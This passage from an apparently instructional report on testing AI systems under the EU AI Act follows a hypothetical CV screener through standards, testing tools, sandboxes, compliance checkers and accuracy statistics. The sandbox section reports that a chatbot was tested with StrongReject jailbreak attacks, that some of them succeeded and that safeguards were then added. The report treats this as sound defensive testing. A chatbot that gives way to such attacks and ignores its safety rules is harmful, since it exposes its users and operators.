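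### Why general standards leave out the thresholds

Even with a finished standard on accuracy, the company may not know whether 85% is enough. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. An error rate that people would accept in content moderation could be intolerable in medical diagnosis.

Their deeper reason is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A program that predicts when a machine will break down has little effect by itself. The risk depends on how technicians interpret the prediction, how they change the maintenance schedule and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it. Likewise, the significance of the CV screener's 86% would depend on whether a recruiter looks through the rejected applications.

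They therefore propose two layers. General standards would specify families of tests, the processes a provider must follow and the form of the evidence. Sector profiles would add the thresholds. For software that helps decide which patients to treat first, a profile could set the minimum shares of ill patients the program must detect and of healthy patients it must clear, for a stated range of disease rates. It could also require the program's confidence estimates to stay reliable across demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would not have to learn new methods for each sector.

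The argument against a single threshold for all AI systems is convincing, but it also applies within sectors. Missing some good applicants does less harm to a warehouse that needs 500 seasonal workers than to a hospital that needs one surgeon, so a hiring profile with a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. Applicants might see it differently from employers, since losing a warehouse job matters to the person who needed it. Profiles would have to be narrow, so a great many would have to be written.

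Until then, the provider sets the thresholds for most systems in Annex III, including the CV screener. Employers can demand a higher threshold in their contracts, but they seldom see the errors it would prevent. Market surveillance authorities and courts can decide that 85% was not appropriate, but only once the system is in use. Qualified applicants, who have the most to lose from a low threshold, have no part in setting it.

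When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose releasing the system in stages, with safeguards, and watching for early signs of harm. This works best when failures are visible, but the screener's most harmful errors are hidden. Staged release would therefore help only if recruiters also assessed a random sample of rejected applicants, which costs money and which employers may not do voluntarily.

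Without setting a numerical threshold or waiting for the profiles, a general standard could require providers to compare the system with the process it replaces, state who bears each kind of error, and publish their chosen threshold with the reasons for it. Bisconti and Galisai already want evaluation plans, statements of uncertainty and a rule, fixed in advance, for when changes trigger a new evaluation. Applying similar requirements to the choice of threshold seems a modest step.

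### The dispute over who writes the standards

The people who draft the accuracy standard will have influence even if they set no thresholds. For example, if they let providers report only the percentage of correct decisions, the CV-screening company could leave the 100 qualified applicants its system rejected out of its headline result.

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to make the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents public, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. Its legal argument rests partly on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group reasons that the public should therefore be able to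 see who writes them. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute has also warned that large corporations can dominate the process because the wider consultation required by the Act is not binding.

The European Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity based on consensus. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write the standards. The Commission has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as it fits the law. In an earlier letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) named several participating organisations, including the consumer group ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC and the children's rights group 5Rights. It added that experts in fundamental rights were much more involved than in standards for other product laws.

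Whether the committee is balanced depends on its full membership, which a list of some of the participants does not show. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials answered that they held no documents containing them. The complaint about secrecy therefore seems stronger than the claim that large companies dominate, which outsiders cannot properly check and the Commission is badly placed to refute.

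The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, and the standards receive a meaningful review before approval. Anjinho still suggested that the Commission use the means it has to encourage those organisations to be more open.

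Two days later, the Ombudsman's office published this request under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and in April Anjinho was still asking whether the Commission had any legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations. But the five standards in the table are unfinished, so greater openness could still affect them.

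## Choosing a tool and knowing what it covers

Once the CV-screening company has written its acceptance criteria, it needs software to measure its program against them. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as of July 2025. Working out which of the AI Act's requirements a tool addresses is harder than finding a tool.

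Singapore's AI Verify is a good main example because anyone can download it and read the checklists.

### What AI Verify checks

Two Singaporean regulators, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022 and published its source code about a year later. It consists of a testing framework, which is a set of process checks, and a software toolkit, which runs technical tests, records the answers to the process checks and combines everything in a report. The regulators consulted companies including Google, Microsoft and X0PA AI, which sells recruitment software.

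The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* groups its process checks under 11 principles. The toolkit has technical tests for only three of them.

| Principle | Process checks | Technical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
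| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

The checks add up to 106, but the toolkit's documentation still lists 85, probably because it was written before a May 2025 update extended the framework to generative AI. A company that publishes its results should therefore state which version it used.

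Each check links a principle to an outcome, a process that should produce the outcome, and evidence that the process exists. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people affected by a system can find out about its purpose, limitations and risks. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The CV-screening company could therefore complete the check by writing a policy, even if it never gave applicants this information.

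Of the 106 checks, 89 belong to the eight principles without technical tests. Safety has the most checks, 17, and for all of them the toolkit only records what the company reports about itself. Such reports can still be useful, because running the program can't reveal facts like who approved the screener's release. But a reader has to trust the company's answers or ask to see the documents behind them.

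The Foundation has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, which should save work for companies that use both. Neither AI Verify nor ISO/IEC 42001 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### How the toolkit tests a model

The toolkit tests models as black boxes, which means it runs the model on test data and examines the output, not the model's internal workings. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, the user needs the model, a test dataset, the correct answers and a background dataset that represents the wider population. A suitable dataset can serve more than one of these purposes.

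The AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* lists three ways to load a model. The user can upload the model alone, upload it with the code that prepares its data, or connect the toolkit to a model that runs elsewhere. All three accept tables of data, and the second also accepts images.

None of these toolkits accepts free text, which is a problem for testing a program that reads CVs. If the program first turns each CV into a row of numbers, such as years of experience and level of education, the toolkit can test the part that scores the row but not the part that reads the CV. If the company prepares a clean table for the test, the results won't show whether the program misreads two-column CVs.

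The choice of model is limited too. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*, users can upload only some binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, and some regression models, which predict a number. The model and the test data can each be up to 4 GB. The project's pages differ slightly on which machine-learning libraries work. The *FAQs* list TensorFlow, for instance, but it is missing from the models listed in the foundation's *Understanding the AI Verify Test Engine*. An engineer should try loading the model before anyone promises a customer a report.

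The FAQs recommend 100 test data points, because larger samples take longer to process. That is far too few for the CV screener. A random 100 of its 2,000 test applicants would include about 20 qualified people from group A and 15 from group B. In the full test, the program shortlisted 90% of the qualified applicants in group A and 80% in group B. At those rates, it would shortlist 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 15 in the smaller sample. If two more people from group B happened to make the shortlist, group B would appear to do better than group A.

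The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes the tests. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups, the explainability tests estimate how much each input affects the output, and the robustness tests measure how accuracy changes when the test data is altered, for example by blurring images. Accuracy is not one of the 11 principles, but the robustness tests report it for the unaltered data.

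### A report without a pass mark

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, users of the toolkit start by designing the report. They lay out its pages with ready-made elements, such as a bar chart of fairness metrics or a pie chart of the safety checks, and then supply only the files and answers those elements need. This is efficient, but a company that leaves out the fairness chart never has to supply the data for it.

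Templates reduce the problem by fixing a report's contents in advance. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Stock Reports* includes one for classification models. The accompanying elements cover the use case, the model, an overall summary and the status of the technical tests, and they explain each type of test.

The AI Verify toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). Companies set their own benchmarks, and the tests show whether their systems perform as claimed. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information warned in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that a system tested this way could still be biased or unsafe.

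According to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website from the pilot phase, benchmarks would come later, once companies had used the toolkit, shared their experience and agreed on acceptable levels for each industry. The toolkit's documentation still lists metrics without thresholds, so the CV-screening company would have to supply its own 85% criterion.

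The company would also have to choose among eight ways of comparing error rates between groups. The screener shortlists 10% of unqualified applicants in each group, so the false positive rates are equal. But it rejects 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B. If the company published only the false positive rates, its report would be misleading even though every number in it was correct.

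For generative AI, the Foundation offers separate software called Project Moonshot. In October 2026, Singapore also launched a starter kit for testing AI agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The government also introduced an accreditation programme for outside firms that test AI, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Accreditation might increase trust in test results more than another toolkit would, because companies mostly run AI Verify on their own systems.

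### Open libraries and Dioptra

A company with capable engineers may prefer to build its own tests from open-source software, such as AI Fairness 360 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which both began at IBM. Another option is Dioptra, a platform from NIST, the US standards institute, for running and recording experiments on models.

| Tool | What the user supplies | Properties measured | Output | Maintained by |
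|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify toolkit | Model, test data, correct answers, process-check answers | Fairness, explainability, robustness | Report with charts and a summary of the process checks | AI Verify Foundation |
| AI Fairness 360 | Data or predictions, correct answers, group membership | Fairness of data and predictions | Metrics; methods for reducing bias | Open-source project, under the Linux Foundation since 2020 |
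| Fairlearn | Predictions, correct answers, group membership | Performance and error rates by group | Metrics; methods for reducing bias | Open-source contributors |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Model and data | Resistance to deliberate attacks | Attack results; defences | Open-source project, under the Linux Foundation since 2020 |
| Dioptra | Model, data and a definition of the experiment | Whatever the experiment measures, often the effect of attacks | Repeatable record of the experiment | NIST |

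The three libraries give an engineer numbers that somebody still has to explain to managers and regulators, but the company can combine the libraries freely. AI Verify now allows some of this too. For example, users can install and run its *SHAP Toolbox*, a single explainability test, without the rest of the toolkit.

A tool with a respected owner may no longer be maintained. The Linux Foundation's AI branch took in AI Fairness 360 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox together (LF AI, 2020). In March 2025 the Linux Foundation's *AI Trust & Ethics Toolkits*, a list of selected projects, showed 696 contributors from 72 organisations for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox but didn't include AI Fairness 360. The omission doesn't prove that work on AI Fairness 360 has stopped, and the list isn't fully reliable. It shows no contributors at all for Giskard, another testing package, which can't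 be right. The date of a tool's latest release and the replies to recent bug reports are better evidence of whether it is maintained.

### Software for regulatory sandboxes

The CV-screening company could also test its program under official supervision. By August 2027, every EU member state must have a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which a provider develops or tests a system with guidance from an authority. The provider then receives an exit report, which it can use as evidence in a later conformity assessment. Participation is voluntary, and the core activities are free for start-ups and small companies.

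*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) sets out 11 requirements for the software that such testing needs. The software must let testers choose tests for each case, combine results from outside tools, accept plug-ins and run on the provider's own computers. It must give each participant a suitable view of the results, restrict what each can see and generate reports automatically. Its core code must be open source. It must also store results in a common format, keep a log that reveals tampering and be secure against attack.

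Buscemi and colleagues rated six existing tools and methods against this list and judged AI Verify the closest in purpose. They marked it down because they found no documented way to bring in results from arbitrary outside tools. That seems a little strict, because AI Verify accepts plug-ins. Each outside tool needs its own plug-in, but the Configurator, the software Buscemi and colleagues built, also needs new code to connect each tool.

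Buscemi and colleagues rated the Configurator in the same table. They report that they partly tested the features for three of the 11 requirements in a pilot and did not test those for five others. How well the tool meets the last three, on the log, storage and security, depends heavily on where it is installed. They are unusually open about these gaps, but they based the requirements partly on their own experience in the pilot, so their tool unsurprisingly suits the list better than tools built for other purposes.

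The pilot tested an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates trial sandboxes, acted as the authority. A tester from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology used two tests. One was StrongReject, a collection of attacks designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The other, written for the pilot, measured how well the chatbot completed assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

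Some of the StrongReject attacks succeeded. The developers added safeguards, and the chatbot resisted better in a second run. EUSAIR appended the Configurator's report to its official exit report.

The start-up fixed a fault before the product reached the market, which is the purpose of a sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues give no success rates for the attacks, so it is unclear how much the product improved. If the second run used the same attacks as the first, the safeguards may also work better against those attacks than against new ones. The tester ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, and the pilot produced no tamper-evident logs. The pilot therefore shows that the software can turn imported results into a report that a sandbox's organisers will use, but not that it can run an assessment from start to finish.

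Buscemi and colleagues also identify a conflict of interest in the choice of tests. The technical tester selects them in consultation with the provider, who would benefit from easy ones. The authority can require a minimum set, and the report lists the tests selected, so a reader can work out what the tester left out. AI Verify's build-your-own reports would benefit from the same rule.

### Compliance checkers

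Many small companies start with a free website where they answer questions about their system and get a summary of their duties under the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 compliance checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, including one from the European Commission, and two are chatbots. The other two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material such as benchmark results or model documentation.

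The researchers put six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. One of the cases was a provider of CV-screening software.

Of the 12 checkers, ten cover prohibited practices and ten high-risk classification. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Just one of the questionnaires covers any of these articles, and none covers Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The CV-screening company could therefore learn from a questionnaire that its program is high-risk without having to say how many qualified applicants the program rejects.

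These counts show whether a checker covers an article, not whether it does so correctly. Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the right legal answer for every result. A gap isn't a fault in a checker offered only as a tool for classifying systems. Both chatbots cover all of Articles 9 to 15, but what their answers include can depend on how the user words the question.

Tao and colleagues also searched the 48 reports for hedging words such as "may" and "likely". On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained at least one, and the averages for individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%. In collections of mostly scientific writing, the figure is between 13% and 23%, but the researchers offer this comparison only as a rough guide because compliance reports have a different purpose.

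A word count can't distinguish necessary caution from vagueness. "You may need a notified body" is a reasonable answer when the user hasn't specified whether the system is biometric. "The provider may choose internal control" also contains "may", but it states a definite right. The Commission's checker has one of the highest rates, 83%, but Tao and colleagues rank it among the three strongest overall. The 92% rate comes from a checker whose reports average about three sentences, so it is based on roughly 20 sentences in total.

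The researchers' suggestion for better reports is more useful than the percentage. They suggest that a report state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the conclusion would change once the user supplied it.

Their measure of practical advice depends heavily on what counts as an instruction. They found 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", and 168 of them (76%) contained no instruction that the user could carry out. The share falls to 15% if a statement of a legal duty counts as an instruction. The reports evidently name duties more often than they explain how to fulfil them.

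Poor input may be a bigger problem than poor wording. Tao and colleagues found no checker that tested the user's answers for gaps or contradictions before giving a result. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot corrected its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but it might have changed a correct answer just as readily.

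### What reviews of tools have found

Tools tend to have the same gaps, so combining them may still leave some areas poorly covered. In the OECD's catalogue, Papademas and colleagues found that transparency has the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The catalogue also includes 24 certification schemes and quality marks, which mainly cover testing finished systems and monitoring them in use. They provide little coverage of planning and data collection, although faults from those stages can be expensive to repair later.

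The researchers relied on the OECD's own labels and counted tools without judging their quality. One good security tool may be more useful than 50 transparency checklists.

In *Decoding AI ethics*, Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025) analysed 87 ethics tools and also found that some principles get much more attention than others. Most of the tools treat ethics as a matter of technology, or of technology and the people around it, and only a few consider society more widely. Portegies and colleagues were also concerned about how often the tools rely on self-assessment. The CV-screening company already assesses itself under internal control, so a second self-assessment by questionnaire would not add an outside reviewer.

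An older review found a more basic fault: some tools recommended unsuitable measurements. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined tools from governments and international organisations. They found that more than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the number of tools examined at 18, so the finding concerns seven.

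Because a mention was enough for a tool to be counted, the percentage doesn't show how many tools would have given a user a wrong result. But Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 items with the same problem in the OECD's catalogue, so an official listing doesn't guarantee quality. VentureBeat also points to a conflict of interest, because Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the methods and build many of the systems that people measure with them.

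### Questions to ask before relying on a tool

- Does the test start where real use starts? For the CV screener, that means with a CV and not with a table that an engineer has tidied up.
- Which of Articles 9 to 15 does the tool address, and does it do so by running the system or by asking for documents? The company will need other evidence for the rest.
- Who chose the tests, metrics and thresholds, and did they choose before seeing any results?
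- Has anyone tested the tool? The company could build a version of the screener that deliberately rejects half the qualified applicants in group B, and see whether the fault is obvious to someone who reads only the report.
- Could an outsider repeat the result? That requires the versions of the tool and the model, the settings and the test data.
- Where does the information go? AI Verify runs on the company's own computers, whereas a website may keep the description of an unreleased product.
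- Is the tool up to date with the law? Tao and colleagues selected their checkers in September 2025, ten months before the amendment, and a checker that nobody has revised since then will give the CV-screening company a deadline of August 2026.

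## Testing accuracy before release

Once the CV-screening company has a criterion and suitable software, it can test the program's accuracy. It runs the program on people for whom it already knows the right answer, then uses the results to estimate how often the program will be right about people the program has never seen.

The usual reference is ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which covers classifiers such as the CV screener. The tester decides which task to assess, specifies the metrics, plans and runs the evaluation, collects the program's outputs and calculates the results. ISO/IEC marked the specification for revision in May 2024, but the 2022 text is still the current edition. Its planned replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026),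 has a wider scope and has been a registered draft since 29 May 2026. TS 4213 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but it is a sensible method to cite until the European standard on accuracy is finished.

### Building the test set

TS 4213 forbids any overlap between test data and training data. A program trained on an applicant's CV and the right answer may reproduce that answer when tested on the same CV. TS 4213 only recommends that the test data represent the system's intended use.

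Besides removing identical CVs, the company should keep all of a person's applications together, in either the training data or the test data. TS 4213 gives the example of a program that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers, using several recordings of each person. If one speaker's recordings are in both the training and test data, the program can recognise the voice instead of judging the accent. The screener has the same problem with anyone who applied twice and updated their CV in between.

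In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise testers to decide first what will be new when the program is in use. If the company plans to sell the screener to employers outside the training data, it should leave some employers out of training and test on their applications. Otherwise the program may do well because it has learned the habits of one hospital's recruiters. Repeating such a test would give stable results without showing how well the program works for other employers.

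The same reasoning applies to the size of the test. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the claim is about performance on new people. If the company's 2,000 applications had come from 500 people, the company should have counted them as 500 cases.

### Metrics and baselines

Across both groups, the test produced 600 true positives (TP), 130 false positives (FP), 1,170 true negatives (TN) and 100 false negatives (FN), where a positive is a shortlisted applicant. The table applies the formulas in TS 4213 to these counts. For comparison, it also includes a program that rejects everyone and a hypothetical stricter version of the screener that shortlists 520 people, 500 of them qualified.

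| Metric | Formula | CV screener | Reject everyone | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 1,770 / 2,000 = 88.5% | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 600 / 700 = 85.7% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 600 / 730 = 82.2% | Undefined | 96.2% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1,170 / 1,300 = 90.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,200 / 1,430 = 83.9% | 0% | 82.0% |

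Recall is the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, and precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The F1 score combines the two. The stricter version is more accurate, but it rejects 200 qualified applicants instead of 100 and so falls far short of the company's criterion, which is recall. In experiments on 2,047 datasets, Roth (2026, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*) found that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of them.

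A program that rejected every applicant would be 65% accurate, because 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants are unqualified. The screener's 88.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Suppose only 5% of applicants for a specialist post are qualified, and the screener makes errors at the same rates. Out of 2,000 applicants, it would shortlist 86 of the 100 qualified people and 190 unqualified ones. Its accuracy would rise to 89.8%, but less than a third of the shortlist would be qualified, and rejecting everyone would be 95% accurate. An employer should therefore ask what share of the test applicants were qualified before relying on the company's precision figure.

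A more demanding baseline is the method the employer would use without the program, which might be a recruiter's judgement or a simple rule such as requiring a licence and three years' experience. TS 4213 requires testers to compare models on the same test data. The company justified its criterion with the recruiters' 80%, but that figure came from similar applications, not these 2,000, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be.

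Researchers often report another metric, the AUC (area under the curve). For the screener, this would be the chance that a randomly chosen qualified applicant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off score for the shortlist, which makes it useful for comparing models. But an employer uses one cut-off, and the AUC doesn't measure how many qualified applicants fall below it.

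### How far chance could move the result

A different 2,000 applicants would have produced slightly different figures. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p, measured on n people, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Accuracy on the 2,000 test applicants is 88.5%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Recall is calculated from only the 700 qualified applicants, so its margin is wider, at 2.6 points, and its interval runs from 83.1% to 88.3%.

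The company's criterion of 85% lies inside that interval, so the program's true recall could well be below 85% even though it passed. The whole interval would have been above 85% if the program had shortlisted at least 613 of the 700 qualified applicants instead of 600. With recall still at 85.7%, the company would have needed about 9,200 qualified applicants, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

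Small tests are much less precise. A recall of 80% measured on 30 qualified people has a margin of about 14 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The formula for this margin also becomes unreliable with so few people. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which concerns tests of language models, advises against using it below a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, gives about 63% to 90% here.

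Many researchers don't report uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined 12 studies that predicted civil wars and found that nine compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. They also examined a study that reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data containing only 11 outbreaks of war, and they give a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure.

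Developers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. TS 4213 cautions that this doesn't assess the final model, which developers usually retrain on all the data. The confidence intervals can also mislead, because the rounds share most of their training data and so their scores are not independent. Roth calculated 95% intervals the usual way on 1,833 datasets, and they contained the result from a large held-out sample only 55% of the time.

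### Calibration

If the screener shows employers a probability that each applicant is qualified, the company should also check whether those probabilities are right. It can sort applicants into bands by stated probability and count how many in each band are qualified. Suppose the program shortlists everyone at 50% or above, and the 2,000 test applicants divide like this:

| Stated probability | Applicants | Average stated | Qualified | Observed share |
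|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1,070 | 4% | 40 | 3.7% |
| 10% to 49% | 200 | 20% | 60 | 30% |
| 50% to 84% | 300 | 75% | 213 | 71% |
| 85% or more | 430 | 95% | 387 | 90% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of people in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated_b − observed_b|

Here n_b is the number of people in band b and N is the total. The result is only 2.8 percentage points, but the error in the second band is 10 points. The program gave the people in that band, all of whom were rejected, an average probability of 20% of being qualified, when 30% of them were. With 200 people in the band, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A recruiter who used the stated probabilities to decide which rejections to review would underestimate these applicants.

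The calibration error also depends on the bands. If the company merged all four into one, the error would fall to 0.8 points without any change to the program. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require calibration curves, along with the method and bands used to produce them. TS 4213 has no clause devoted to calibration, so a company could follow it closely without ever checking calibration.

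### Leakage from the test into the model

Leakage happens when a model benefits during development or testing from information it will not have in real use. One example is a test set that includes applicants from the training data. Another is a field such as "interview date", which recruiters fill in only for people they already like. A model that uses this field will score very well in the test but fail on new applicants, for whom the field is empty.

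In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals include only papers that reviewers caught, so they are a minimum and a poor guide to how common leakage is overall, but it can be very common within a single field. One review of legal research on the list found leakage or related faults in 156 of 171 papers.

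Four of the 12 civil war studies claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and all four contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the studies and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

Newer experiments measure which forms of leakage distort test results the most. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 comparisons on eight datasets, each between a clean procedure and the same procedure with one deliberate mistake. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised the AUC by 1.5 points on average (on a scale of 0 to 100). Using the test answers to help choose the model's inputs raised it by 1.9 points.

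The largest rise, 2.4 points, came from "target encoding", which replaces a category with the average outcome of the people in it. The CV screener might replace each university's name with the share of applicants from there who were qualified. If the company calculates that share before setting the test applicants aside, and only two applicants come from a particular university, the share nearly reveals whether each of them was qualified. Sharma used a category with no predictive value, so the whole gain was false. In a follow-up with one type of model, the gain was 5.9 points with about two people per category and 0.6 points with 50.

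By contrast, rescaling all the data before separating the test cases had almost no effect, though textbooks often warn against it. Roth found the same on 2,047 datasets. It is still a mistake, but an auditor with limited time should look first for duplicates and for inputs built from the test answers. Both researchers worked with tables of data and mostly with conventional models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a program that reads the text of CVs.

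*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reviewed published studies and similarly found that those with more severe leakage reported higher accuracy. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Sharma's paired comparisons.

### What the labels record

Every metric above depends on someone's decision about who was qualified. The cheapest source of labels is the employer's own records, where "qualified" means that a recruiter invited the person to an interview. A recall of 85.7% would then mean that the program selected 85.7% of the applicants whom past recruiters had invited. If those recruiters routinely passed over people with career breaks, the program would score well for doing the same, and its score would fall if it selected good applicants they had missed.

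Later job performance is closer to what employers want to know, but they can measure it only for people they hired, so they don't know how the rejected applicants would have done.

The company instead asked recruiters to judge all 2,000 applicants without seeing the program's scores. TS 4213 suggests measuring how far such judges agree with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

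Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two recruiters each consider 35% of the applicants qualified and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 54.5% by chance, so kappa is 0.78, which most people would call good. But the recruiters disagree about 200 applicants, almost as many as the 230 the program got "wrong", and some of those errors may be the recruiters' own. Even high agreement doesn't prove the recruiters right, because two recruiters from the same firm may share the same prejudices, which is also a problem for fairness testing.

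### Reusing the test set

If the program fails, the engineers will want to adjust it and run the test again on the same people. A program with a true recall of 84% would still have about a one in four chance of passing by shortlisting at least 595 of 700 qualified applicants. If the company tried five such versions and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be about three in four. Versions of one program tend to make similar errors, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above one in four.

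*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the model and the test set stop being independent as soon as test results influence the choice of model. Hiding the test data from the engineers doesn't prevent this.

It is disputed how much choosing a configuration by its test score inflates that score in practice. Roth found that the configuration with the highest test score out of ten had an AUC 0.04 higher, on average, than one picked at random. Part of that gain was probably real, because the highest scorer is often a better model.

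In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made a fairer comparison by training 36,000 image and language models and choosing among the same 30 configurations twice, once using separate validation data and once using the test data. Choosing on the test data inflated the average accuracy in all 40 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. In 35 of them, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

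That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which model is best, but much less so for a company with a fixed pass mark. The screener passed by 0.7 points, so one point of inflation could have turned a fail into a pass. Fregonara and colleagues also chose configurations at random. Engineers who study each result before making the next change could inflate the score further.

The company should also choose the cut-off score on validation data, freeze that version and run the test once. If it set the cut-off after seeing the test results, it could lower the score until the 595th qualified applicant reached the shortlist. The program could then fail only on precision. Sharma puts this kind of tuning among the mistakes of highest concern, and TS 4213 requires developers to tune without any information from the test set.

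After a failed test, the system needs to be tested again on new applicants. If two recruiters spend five minutes on each of 2,000 CVs, a fresh test set takes more than 300 hours of work, so it is tempting to reuse the old one. As a compromise, a separate team can hold the answers and report a new score only when a version has improved by a clear margin, a method known in machine-learning competitions as the Ladder. This keeps a test set reliable for more attempts, but the accuracy figure in the instructions for use should still come from applicants who were not used in any of those attempts.

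## Testing robustness and reliability

The company's accuracy test ran each of the 2,000 applications through the screener once, as submitted. It can't show what would happen if the company ran the same CV again, if the applicant had used another template, or if somebody had tried to fool the screener. Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity as well as accuracy, so the company has to test all three cases. Reports often merge the results into one "robustness score", although a screener can do well on one test and badly on another.

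| Property | Test | Metric | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the same applications several times on the same version | Share of applicants whose decision ever changes | Any change, unless the provider set a tolerance beforehand |
| Robustness to ordinary disturbance | Alter each application in a way that should not matter and compare the results | Share of decisions that change; fall in accuracy | Either figure exceeds a limit set beforehand |
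| Robustness to deliberate attack | Search for the most damaging change within stated limits | Share of cases that the program gets right and no attack overturns | The share falls below a limit set beforehand |

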